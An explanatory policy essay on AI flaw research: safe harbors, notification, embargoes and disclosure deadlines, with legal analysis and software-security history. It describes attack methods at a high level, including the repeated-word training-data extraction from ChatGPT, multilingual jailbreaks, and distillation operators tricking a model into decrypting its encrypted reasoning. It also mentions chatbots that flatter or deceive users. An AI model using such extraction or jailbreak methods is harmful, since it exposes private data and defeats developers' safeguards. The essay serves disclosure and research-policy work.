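# Mandatory notification and coordinated disclosure as conditions on AI flaw research

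## What conditions could be placed on AI flaw research, and why would anyone want them?

AI flaw research means testing AI systems to find and document behaviour that developers or users would want fixed, such as security holes, failing safeguards and harmful outputs. People outside the company that built the system do much of this research. Since 2024, researchers, companies and legislators have proposed protecting these outsiders from lawsuits and account bans, usually on conditions. A researcher might have to register with the developer before starting, report flaws privately, wait before publishing, or send reports through a central body. These conditions have become more contentious as American developers try to stop rivals from copying their models, because testing a model and copying it can look similar to the company that runs it.

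Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot's safeguards hold up in languages for which it has little training data. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists this kind of weakness among the discoveries of outside testers. The researcher translates a few forbidden requests into forty languages, varies the wording and sends ten thousand prompts from one account over a weekend. The chatbot is closed, meaning that people can use it over the internet but the developer keeps the underlying model to itself. So the developer sees an account, a payment method and many similar prompts.

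That traffic closely resembles a copying campaign. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists the hallmarks of such a campaign as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training another model. The imagined researcher's traffic has the volume and the repetition but probably not the valuable content, since a rival has little use for thousands of refusals in forty languages. But a researcher testing how a model reasons, or how it writes code under attack, would be collecting the content a rival wants.

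Counting prompts per account does not help much either. The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 produced over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 per account on average. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, 2026, about four each. By volume alone, the lone researcher with ten thousand prompts stands out far more than the average account in either case. Coordination across accounts is what revealed the campaigns.

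The methods can overlap as well. In July, the operators copied encrypted records of a model's reasoning out of one conversation, then asked the model in another conversation to decrypt them into plain text. In August, outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI. Anyone confirming a flaw like that has to do what the operators did, on a smaller scale.

### Copying through outputs and stealing the weights

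Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". In its older form, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible answer. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the word now also covers collecting a strong model's written answers or reasoning as training data, and using the strong model to grade a weaker one. Developers routinely distill their own models. For example, Toner (2026) says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google distills its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

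Distillation is called extraction when someone does it to a closed model without permission. Anthropic calls such cases "distillation attacks". OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term "adversarial distillation", defined as systematic and unauthorized use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another model.

Whether a developer permits distillation is less clear than these definitions suggest. Developers' terms generally forbid using outputs to build competing models, but Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, points out that companies have seldom enforced the ban. Elon Musk conceded in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Toner adds that academics commonly distill from commercial models, and that most people in the field accept this as long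 as the result does not compete with the original. Lambert would therefore drop the phrase "distillation attack" and call the objectionable conduct jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its restrictions) or abuse of access. American security agencies make a similar distinction. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies' advisory of September 8, 2026 accused six Chinese companies of coordinated extraction and account misuse but called distillation itself a legitimate technique.

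Stealing a model outright means taking its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. For a leading system, that file is probably several terabytes. Whoever takes it can run or modify the model at will. Toner is clear that distillation cannot give a rival the model itself. It lets the rival speed up or skip some stages of building its own model, mainly by supplying training data.

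Stealing a model's weights requires getting into the company's internal systems, which no serious proposal for a research exemption would cover. Distillers, however, use the same access as every customer. OpenAI says that the operators in July broke no encryption and compromised no database, but manipulated the model through ordinary conversations. Flaw researchers also manipulate models this way, so a rule against extraction that is based only on the conversations will apply to them unless it includes an exception.

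### Four legal risks in the United States

The most immediate risk is a breach of contract. Everyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, which incorporate a usage policy listing forbidden uses. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that the terms of popular systems prohibit much of flaw research, including jailbreaks and attempts to get past safety guardrails. A breach entitles the company to close the account or sue. The image-generation company Midjourney also warned users that it would collect from them any money it lost because they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property. The licence of Meta's Llama 2 model ended a user's rights if the user's side relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. A tester who draws out forbidden content may thus break the same contract as a copier who builds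 a competitor, though usually under a different clause.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, allows lawsuits and prosecutions against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the authorization they have. It threatens researchers less since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court interpreted it to cover entering parts of a system that a person may not enter, regardless of motive. Sokhansanj concludes that an ordinary breach of terms is generally not enough for liability. However, someone who returns through false accounts, borrowed credentials or proxies after the company has blocked them may well fall under the Act.

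If a developer suspends a researcher's account halfway through a study and the researcher opens another under a different name to finish it, the researcher risks violating the CFAA as well as breaching a contract. Since 2022, Department of Justice policy has been that "good-faith security research should not be charged". But the policy applies to prosecutors, so companies can still sue. It also defines good faith in terms of correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability", which fits poorly with a study of whether a chatbot produces hate speech.

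Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Most violations lead to civil suits, though wilful circumvention for commercial gain can be a crime. The section may not fit AI testing well. A jailbreak gets around a model's refusal, but the answer it produces may not be a copyrighted work, since American law protects AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough of the authorship. Longpre and colleagues still consider section 1201 a real risk, because it hampered software security researchers badly enough that they sought an exemption, which the Copyright Office grants in periodic rulemakings.

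Trade secret law protects information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Sokhansanj thinks it offers weak protection against distillation, because anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs. A federal appeals court allowed a claim over mass scraping of online insurance quotes to proceed in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, but that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code. A more recent suit claimed misappropriation through jailbreaking but settled before any court reached the merits.

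In the analysis published in July 2026, however, Sokhansanj acknowledged that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full nonpublic reasoning, but found no evidence that they could. In September, OpenAI disclosed that the July operators had got its models to reproduce protected reasoning in visible form. A company that encrypts its models' reasoning has a much better argument that the reasoning is secret. It could make that argument against a copier and, it appears, against a researcher who extracts a sample to prove that the flaw exists.

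Many kinds of testing almost certainly breach the provider's terms. The three statutory or trade secret theories are contestable and depend on details, but they may still worry a researcher without a legal department.

### Suspension, and two kinds of safe harbor

A developer can end a research project without going to court by closing the researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. In the one case they describe, an artist who had shown that Midjourney reproduced protected images repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to start again. For an academic, the larger loss is often the other work that depended on the same account.

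Automated defences against copying add a milder version of this problem. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, though the company may still charge for legitimate requests they block. This figure is less informative about flaw researchers than about customers in general, because researchers make up a tiny share of traffic and their prompts are unusually likely to resemble real attempts at copying.

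Lawsuits and suspensions are separate threats, so Longpre and colleagues ask developers for a separate promise on each. In a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to threaten or bring legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The proposed wording waives DMCA claims, treats the research as authorized under the CFAA, and lifts terms-of-service restrictions for the research. It has no separate clause on trade secrets, so a researcher would have to rely on the general promise not to sue. A company also cannot promise immunity from criminal law. This matters most for tests of image generators, because producing certain images is illegal whatever the purpose.

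A technical safe harbor protects a researcher's account. Under the template wording, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts engaged in good-faith research, offers a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and reinstates researchers it has wrongly suspended. Without this protection, a researcher who is safe from litigation could still lose access to the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, likewise calls for protection against both threats. It rejects blanket immunity. To be protected, researchers would have to follow responsible disclosure practices and not exfiltrate or misuse sensitive information.

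Companies have been slow to make either promise in full. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) looked at a wider set of AI vendors and found that 115, the largest group in the study, had not updated their disclosure policies for AI vulnerabilities. Some of these vendors do fix AI flaws when they hear of them, but a researcher cannot know that in advance. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard legal safe harbor for AI research that any company can adopt.

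### Five conditions

Almost every version of these protections has conditions. Discussions of "responsible disclosure" tend to conflate several of them, but at least five are worth distinguishing.

| Condition | When it applies | Who receives the information | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior notification | Before testing begins | The developer or an authority | Nobody; the researcher may begin after giving notice |
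| Prior approval | Before testing begins | The developer, an access platform, or a body to which they delegate the decision | Whoever receives the request |
| Reporting after discovery | Once the researcher has found a flaw | Usually the developer | Nobody can stop the test, though the developer can dispute the finding |
| Embargo | Between the private report and publication | The developer has the details while the public waits | Nobody, if the period is fixed; the developer, if publication needs its consent |
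| Central channel | Usually after discovery | A body other than the developer, which passes the report on | The central body, if its rules let it reject reports |

Prior notification and prior approval both require the researcher to contact the developer before testing, but they differ in what happens if the developer doesn't answer. A notification rule lets the researcher go ahead, while an approval rule makes the researcher wait, so silence amounts to a refusal. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* is an example of an approval rule. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one service, and it forbids customers to red-team them (attack them as an adversary would) without OpenRouter's permission. Customers who do so anyway risk a ban from the whole platform, while those with approval avoid having their accounts flagged.

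Registration can fall between notification and approval. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Green (2026) recounts how a weekend hobby project on the encrypted reasoning of AI models got him "certified" as an OpenAI "cyber researcher". Registration is a form of notification if the developer only records who is testing, but it becomes a form of approval if the developer decides who gets the certificate and treats everyone else as a suspect.

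A requirement to report flaws after discovery doesn't affect researchers until they find one. OpenAI, for instance, invites outsiders to submit vulnerabilities they have already found, and pays for some of them. An embargo is an additional condition, since a researcher could otherwise report a flaw one day and publish it the next. Under the model policy of Longpre and colleagues, researchers report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a rule requires reports but sets no such period, researchers and developers could disagree about when the details may be published.

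With a central channel, researchers would report flaws to a shared body rather than to the developer alone. The July campaign shows why that might be useful. OpenAI said the same vulnerability existed in other companies' models, and it shared information with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An outside researcher who had reported the flaw only to OpenAI would have depended on OpenAI to warn everyone else. No single institution currently serves as a central channel for AI flaws. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for AI flaw reporting, describes a fragmented field in which one database collects publicly reported harms, another takes vulnerability reports from users, and the OECD runs a separate incident monitor.

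These conditions can be combined in any way. A safe harbor might require a report and an embargo but no advance notice, or it might allow researchers to notify a university instead of the developer. Saying that research should be "coordinated" with developers doesn't specify which conditions apply.

### The case for conditions and the case against them

One argument for conditions is that if claiming to do research were enough to stop a developer from suspending an account, people copying its models would make that claim. Anthropic says they already do something similar. It named security research programs, educational accounts and startup programs as the routes people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has tightened verification for all three. It gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the 24,000 accounts posed as researchers. One network ran more than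 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customer requests to hide it.

Supporters of firm rules also think the stakes are high. Anthropic argues that models built through extraction are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards, including those against help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on national security, warns that Chinese developers make lasting gains with every generation of American models they distill, just as AI may begin to speed up AI research itself. In April 2026, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

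It is much less clear how much copying contributes to Chinese progress. Toner doubts that it is the main factor. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, against 13 million for MiniMax. Early evidence also suggests that new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). If that holds up and the defences also cover research accounts, distillers would gain less by posing as researchers.

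The opposing worry is that a company could end up controlling the research that examines it. Stanford HAI's brief defends outside research as a way to ensure that AI companies do not "grade their own homework", and a developer that approves the researchers at least chooses who evaluates it. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that personal connections at OpenAI improved access to its programs, while people without connections might never hear back. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, which they admit is an imperfect sample. The companies' written policies are stronger evidence. When Longpre and colleagues looked in 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company with that power could withdraw protection from researchers whose findings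 embarrassed it.

Longpre and colleagues would deal with people who pose as researchers by judging conduct afterwards. Anyone who kept the rules would be protected, and an impostor's claim to protection would fail once someone examined what they had done. This seems right for lawsuits. Courts examine past conduct anyway, so a legal safe harbor gives an impostor very little and doesn't require anyone to get permission in advance.

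Account suspension is the harder case, because automated suspensions happen within seconds or days, long before anyone can review a finished study. Someone copying a model who keeps an account open for another week gets another week's data, whatever a reviewer later concludes. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that an exemption from moderation "may need to be reviewed in advance", or else at the moment of an unfair suspension. They would have universities or other trusted bodies do the advance review, each answerable for misuse traced to its own access keys. Where companies refuse to share that power, they would accept a transparent appeal. So Longpre and colleagues, whose proposal for protecting outside researchers is the best known, still allow a gatekeeper for accounts, and they disagree with developers largely over who it should be.

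## What has software security learned about private reports and publication deadlines, and does it carry over to AI?

Private reports and embargoes come from software security, where researchers have fought over both since the 1990s with vendors, the companies and volunteer projects that maintain software. The usual outcome is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a vulnerability (a bug that an attacker could exploit) tells the vendor privately and publishes later. The embargo starts when the vendor gets the report. Someone testing a program on their own computer ordinarily gives no notice beforehand, so we can learn about reports and embargoes from software security, but little about registration.

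### From full disclosure to deadlines

In the 1990s the main American clearing house for vulnerability reports, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, generally kept a bug secret until the vendor had a fix. Some researchers concluded that vendors were using the secrecy to leave bugs unfixed, so they turned to full disclosure, posting everything they knew, sometimes including working attack code, to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. This let administrators protect their systems and gave vendors a strong reason to fix bugs quickly, but it also gave attackers the same information at the same time.

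CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise in a message to Bugtraq. From October 9, 2000, it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Some critics still thought this was too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Government Technology that withholding information for 45 days because the vendor had no fix "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", but he conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both sides.

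The 45-day publication deadline still stands. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that a shorter one would not realistically help, because 45 days is already tough for a large organization. It also argues that withholding publication until a fix exists would backfire, because people who find bugs and see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they have to go public to coerce the vendor.

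A deadline binds both the researcher, who agrees to wait before publishing, and the vendor, who can't delay publication past the deadline. If the parties agree only to "coordinate", a vendor can put off publication indefinitely by never finishing the patch. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes a 2018 case in which Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, published a significant bug in Microsoft's Edge browser that Microsoft had not fixed within 90 days.

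Most researchers seem willing to report flaws privately without being legally required to. In 2016, a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a survey of about 400 security researchers, in which 92 percent said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. Those who had gone public instead mostly blamed unmet expectations, especially about communication. Only 15 percent expected payment, while 70 percent expected the vendor to keep them informed.

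In the same survey, 60 percent of respondents said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor. The respondents were volunteers, and people who answer a government-backed survey on disclosure probably favor disclosure more than the average hacker, so the 92 percent may be too high. That bias is less likely to explain the fear of lawsuits, which was common even in this cooperative group. This suggests that a vendor who wants private reports should start by promising not to sue. Belgium went further in 2023 and gave good-faith researchers legal protection, provided they report what they find.

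### The clocks get shorter

Project Zero's 90 days became the best-known deadline in the field. In 2021 the team added another 30 days for vendors that fixed a bug in time, so that users could install the patch before attackers read the details. Willis (2025) then announced a trial of what the team calls reporting transparency. Within about a week of each report, Project Zero names the vendor and the product and gives the date on which the 90 days run out, but at that stage it withholds every technical detail.

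In November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that language models have undermined the reasoning behind them. An attacker can now compare the patched program with the old one and work out the bug almost immediately, so keeping the details private after a patch gives users "a false sense of secrecy". Several parties are also more likely to find the same bug independently. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, too many to negotiate over one by one. Under the new rule, the team publishes a set number of days after the report, whether the patch comes early or late, with hardly any exceptions.

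Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. It covers bugs the company finds in other people's software, largely with its own models. For reports made from January 1, 2027, Anthropic will cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity bugs, and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic argues that the old window was based on the assumptions that people would write the fixes and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime. Its researchers now see bugs rediscovered more often.

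VulnCheck is an exception. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, last revised in March 2026, gives vendors 120 days, though the company may share details with its own customers in the meantime.

| Whose clock | Days from report to publication, November 2026 | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | – |
| Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* | 90 | 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 |
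| Anthropic, for bugs in others' software | 90 | 30 for high and critical severity, 45 for others, for reports from January 1, 2027 |
| VulnCheck | 120 | – |

If attackers are already using a bug, Project Zero and Anthropic both aim to publish after seven days.

Silvanovich reports that vendors objected to shortening the deadline abruptly. Doing so would expose unfixed bugs while vendors were still speeding up their processes, and it could lead them to fix a minor bug with a deadline before a serious bug without one. Vendors might also decide that they could never meet the new deadline and stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening its deadline to 30 days in steps.

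Some evidence supports the worry about capacity. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about one in eight. Many of the reports may have been recent, so this share doesn't measure how often maintainers miss deadlines. But a deadline will not make volunteers work faster if they already receive reports faster than they can read them. When Anthropic announced the shorter window, it admitted that it had not published some high- and critical-severity reports already past its 90-day deadline, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. Project Zero has been stricter, with five exceptions in 12 years.

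### Do deadlines speed up patches?

The best-known study is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by the economists Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang. It combines records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to track how long vendors took to patch each vulnerability. It estimates that public disclosure raised the chance that a vendor which had not yet released a patch would do so at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe bugs faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than closed-source vendors.

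That is a large effect of publication itself. A deadline is supposed to work earlier, through the threat of publication, so this result supports deadlines only by inference. The inference seems safe, since a vendor that rushes out a patch once the public knows about a bug has good reason to finish it before then.

A bigger difficulty is that researchers do not choose at random which bugs to publish. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on the statistics of software engineering, used data the economists had shared, covering 2001 to 2003, to plot how long publicly and privately disclosed bugs went without a patch. It contrasted the plot with the "popular belief" that publicity makes vendors patch faster. A plot like this cannot show whether publicity speeds up patching or slows it down. If finders tend to report the most dangerous bugs privately, and vendors fix dangerous bugs first, privately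 reported bugs will be patched sooner for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The economists' estimate adjusts for severity, so it is more informative than a raw comparison, but it can adjust only for what the records contain. The data are also more than twenty years old.

### How long should an embargo last?

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Hao Xu modelled the choice of deadline as a game. A public-minded body such as CERT/CC sets the deadline, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. Patching faster costs the vendor more, but delay increases users' losses because attackers may find the bug on their own. Those losses climb steeply if the bug is published before the patch is released. The vendor bears only part of its users' losses, so it usually patches later than would be best for everyone unless a deadline pushes it to act sooner.

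Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor can take any number of days to finish a patch, at a cost of $3.6 million divided by that number. A 60-day patch then costs $60,000 and a 120-day patch $30,000. Until it is patched, the bug costs users $1,000 a day while it is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public. Lost sales and damage to its reputation cost the vendor a quarter as much.

| Embargo | Day the vendor patches | Cost of patching | Users' losses | Total |
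|---|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 90 days | 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| 60 days | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | 38 | $95,000 | $109,000 | $204,000 |
| None, immediate publication | 38 | $95,000 | $379,000 | $474,000 |

With a 60-day embargo, the vendor patches on the last day. Waiting one more day would save it about $1,000 in engineering costs but add $2,500 to its share of users' losses, because the bug would then be public. If nobody were going to publish, the extra day would add only $250 to its share, and the vendor would wait until day 120 to patch. With a 30-day embargo, the vendor finds it cheaper to patch eight days late than to rush, and the delay adds to users' losses. In this example the 60-day embargo is best, and the 30-day embargo is worse than none because the vendor misses it.

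Both changes that Anthropic describes shorten the best deadline. If attackers rediscover bugs more often, so that even a secret bug costs users $4,000 a day, the best deadline falls from 60 days to about 38. A shorter deadline would not help, because the vendor would still finish the patch on day 38. If AI instead cuts the cost of patching to a quarter of what it was, the best deadline falls to 30 days, and the vendor meets it. The vendors who object to Project Zero are in effect arguing that the threat has grown but patching has not yet become cheap.

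The original model is more general than this. One of its extensions addresses the common complaint that deadlines produce sloppy patches, and there the economists found that a longer embargo does not always lead to a better patch.

All of this assumes that a patch is possible. Without one, the losses in the example never stop, and publication only raises them from $1,000 a day to $10,000. Permanent silence would then be the best policy, but only because the example leaves out any benefit of publication to users. If users who read about a flaw can avoid it, their losses may fall after publication, and every day of embargo does harm. Whether to publish an AI flaw therefore depends largely on whether anyone can fix it and on who can use the information.

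### A 90-day embargo on ChatGPT

By 2023, AI researchers were adopting the 90-day disclosure deadline used in software security. That July, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, found they could make ChatGPT reproduce its training data by asking it to repeat a word, such as "poem", forever. Eventually the model began to produce other text, some of it copied word for word from web pages, including people's contact details. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. They told OpenAI on August 30, waited 90 days and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on November 28. They also sent an early draft to the creators of the open models they had studied.

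By the standards of software security, this was an exemplary disclosure. OpenAI had time to act, and the public got the full method on a date that did not depend on OpenAI's permission. But the researchers warned that the analogy to software was limited. Stopping ChatGPT from repeating words forever blocks one exploit, but the underlying vulnerability is that the model has memorized its training data, which another prompt may extract. Removing that vulnerability could require retraining the model. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was responding to requests to repeat a word forever with a warning that they might violate its rules. This may have protected some people's data, but it also meant that anyone trying to check the published result risked a mark against their account.

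The case also shows the limits of an embargo as a defense against copying. The researchers used ordinary access to send automated queries and collect valuable text, much as someone copying a model would, and told OpenAI only afterwards. An embargo restrains people who want to publish, so it doesn't stop a copier who has no findings to publish. It helps against copying mainly when the flaw itself can be used to copy a model. For example, publishing the trick that exposed OpenAI's encrypted reasoning in July 2026 before OpenAI had fixed the flaw would have given every other distiller the method.

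### Flaws without a patch

Even in ordinary software, vendors and researchers argue about whether a bug is fixed. Silvanovich says Project Zero often had to go back to a vendor several times over a single report to settle the question. Project Zero still tracks fixes, but its publication dates no longer depend on them.

It is much harder to decide whether an AI flaw has been fixed. Suppose a jailbreak worked nine times out of ten before an update and works once in fifty tries after it. The developer could reasonably call that a fix, but an attacker could still use a script to retry the jailbreak until it works. If the embargo lasts "until the flaw is fixed", the developer can prolong the argument over that threshold for as long as it likes. A fixed number of days avoids the argument, so Project Zero's newest rule seems better suited to AI than the older practice of waiting for a patch.

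A closed AI model is in one respect easier to repair than a browser, because the developer changes it once, on its own servers, and users have nothing to install. So there is little reason to add the 30 days that Project Zero used to allow for installation. But the developer can also change the model during the embargo and withdraw the old version, after which outsiders can't check the finding. Software researchers seldom face this problem. AI researchers therefore have to record enough to convince readers who can't repeat the test. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard report form for AI flaws, with elements taken from software security, partly to make findings easier to reproduce.

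Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have the opposite problem. The developer can release a better version and warn the companies that host the old one, but it can't recall the copies on other people's computers. Software has a similar problem with devices that never receive updates. With open weights, though, people can also keep the vulnerable version on purpose, as someone looking for a model without working safeguards would. An embargo gives the developer time to improve the next release but doesn't fix the copies already downloaded.

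Researchers must also decide whom to tell. HackerOne argues that flaws in general-purpose AI can transfer from one platform to another, so disclosure has to be unified. A jailbreak that works on one company's chatbot often works on its competitors', since developers train on similar data with similar methods. Telling only one company leaves the others exposed when the embargo ends, but telling all of them makes the secret harder to keep, and the slowest developer will want the longest wait.

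Software security has handled cases like this, with some difficulty. CERT/CC shares unpublished reports with trusted vendors, often including some whose products turn out not to be vulnerable. Project Zero made exceptions to its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that affected several manufacturers and had no simple fix. Fixes can also be delayed in the supply chain. A chip company may have a fix ready long before phone makers put it into their products, a delay Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model is in the phone maker's position. Reporting transparency would alert it early, but an alert about an AI flaw may be hard to write without giving the flaw away. An attacker learns very little from "a vulnerability in the graphics driver", but the ChatGPT attack can be described in one sentence, and even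 a hint that repetition breaks the model might have been enough for someone to find it.

The biggest difference from software is that some AI flaws harm people without an attacker. A software vulnerability needs an attacker to exploit it, so secrecy protects people for a while. But a chatbot that flatters users into bad decisions or encourages someone's delusions harms the people talking to it. A warning could protect them immediately, so a 90-day embargo on such a finding mostly protects the developer's reputation.

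There is still a case for some notice. The developer may be able to show that the researcher made a mistake, or may turn off a harmful feature within a day. Neither takes close to 90 days or requires the researcher to stay silent until the developer agrees.

### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has turned these distinctions into rules. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently.

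Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Besides ordinary security holes, Transluce includes a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks (methods that defeat a model's restrictions across many subjects) and weaknesses tied to biological or cyber weapons. It will generally tell the developer before publishing. For publicly available systems, it will generally not delay publication more than 60 days after telling the developer, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the flaw may affect other models, Transluce may tell their developers too.

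Most of what Transluce studies is behavioural flaws, including flattery, deception, manipulation, hate speech and effects on users' mental health. For these flaws, it promises no advance notice and decides case by case. It considers whether a specific fix exists or the problem is still scientifically unsolved, and whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw within a reasonable period. It also considers whether secrecy would help the public, or whether people could use the news to choose a safer product while malicious actors gained little from it. The same considerations decide whether an embargo helps in the economists' model once a patch is no longer certain.

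The dividing line is unclear for universal jailbreaks. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities, but its definition requires a feasible fix, and some may not have one. Read strictly, the definition would exclude the worst of them from the 60-day rule. Those cases probably fall under a separate exception, which lets Transluce withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can patch. So for the most dangerous unfixable flaws, Transluce may well keep the details private with no deadline, as the simple model recommends. That seems reasonable for instructions on making a pathogen, but it depends heavily on Transluce's judgement.

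Developers can also lose advance notice. Transluce may withhold it from a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. A developer that wants to hear about flaws first therefore has to make it safe for researchers to report them, which fits what the NTIA survey found about fear of legal action. Withholding notice may harm users, who are exposed if the developer learns of a security hole from the news. Transluce can still notify such a developer, since the wording permits it to withhold notice but does not commit it to doing so.

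Transluce says it designed its disclosure policy to be consistent with requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard issued by the AI Evaluator Forum. The requirement obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. Developers can therefore read in advance when to expect notice, but they do not get to approve the findings. Transluce warns that if it accepts privileged access to a system, the agreement may include confidentiality terms that override its policy. In that case, it promises only to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the contract allows.

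Developers' rules for outsiders who report flaws to them can be quite different. Anthropic's new 30-day deadline applies to other people's software, and *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally doesn't cover reports that outside researchers make to Anthropic. In one version of its bug bounty policy on HackerOne, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives written permission. Project Zero would by then have named the vendor, the product and the publication date.

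## Which laws already make researchers give notice or report, and what happened?

Transluce and Project Zero wrote their own rules on notice and can change them. Legislators have put similar conditions into law, so a researcher who skips a step may lose protection against prosecution or a lawsuit. The oldest of these laws is section 1201 of the US DMCA, passed in 1998. It made exceptions for encryption research, if the researcher first asks for permission, and for security testing, if the tester gets permission.

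### The exceptions of 1998

Section 1201's ban on circumventing access controls has an exception for people who look for flaws in the encryption that protects copyrighted works. They must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, need to break the encryption for their research, and not violate any other law. They must also have "made a good faith effort to obtain authorization before the circumvention". This is closer to prior notification than to prior approval, because a researcher who asks and is ignored or refused has still made the effort.

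Reporting the results is only one factor a court considers. The court looks at whether and when the researcher gave the copyright owner the findings and documentation. It also looks at whether the way the researcher spread the findings advanced knowledge or helped infringers, and at the researcher's training and work in the field. The statute sets no deadline, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a report will count as early enough.

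A federal court in New York applied these factors in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a case about a hacker magazine that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The judge saw no evidence that the defendants had tried to give the film studios any results or had asked for authorization. But he also found that they were not doing encryption research, so the case is little evidence of how a court would treat a genuine researcher who reports late.

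The security-testing exception covers examining a computer for flaws "with the authorization of the owner or operator". People can authorize tests of a router they own, but a closed chatbot runs on the developer's computers, so the developer would have to agree to the test. Here too a court considers what the tester did with the results, including whether they were shared directly with the developer.

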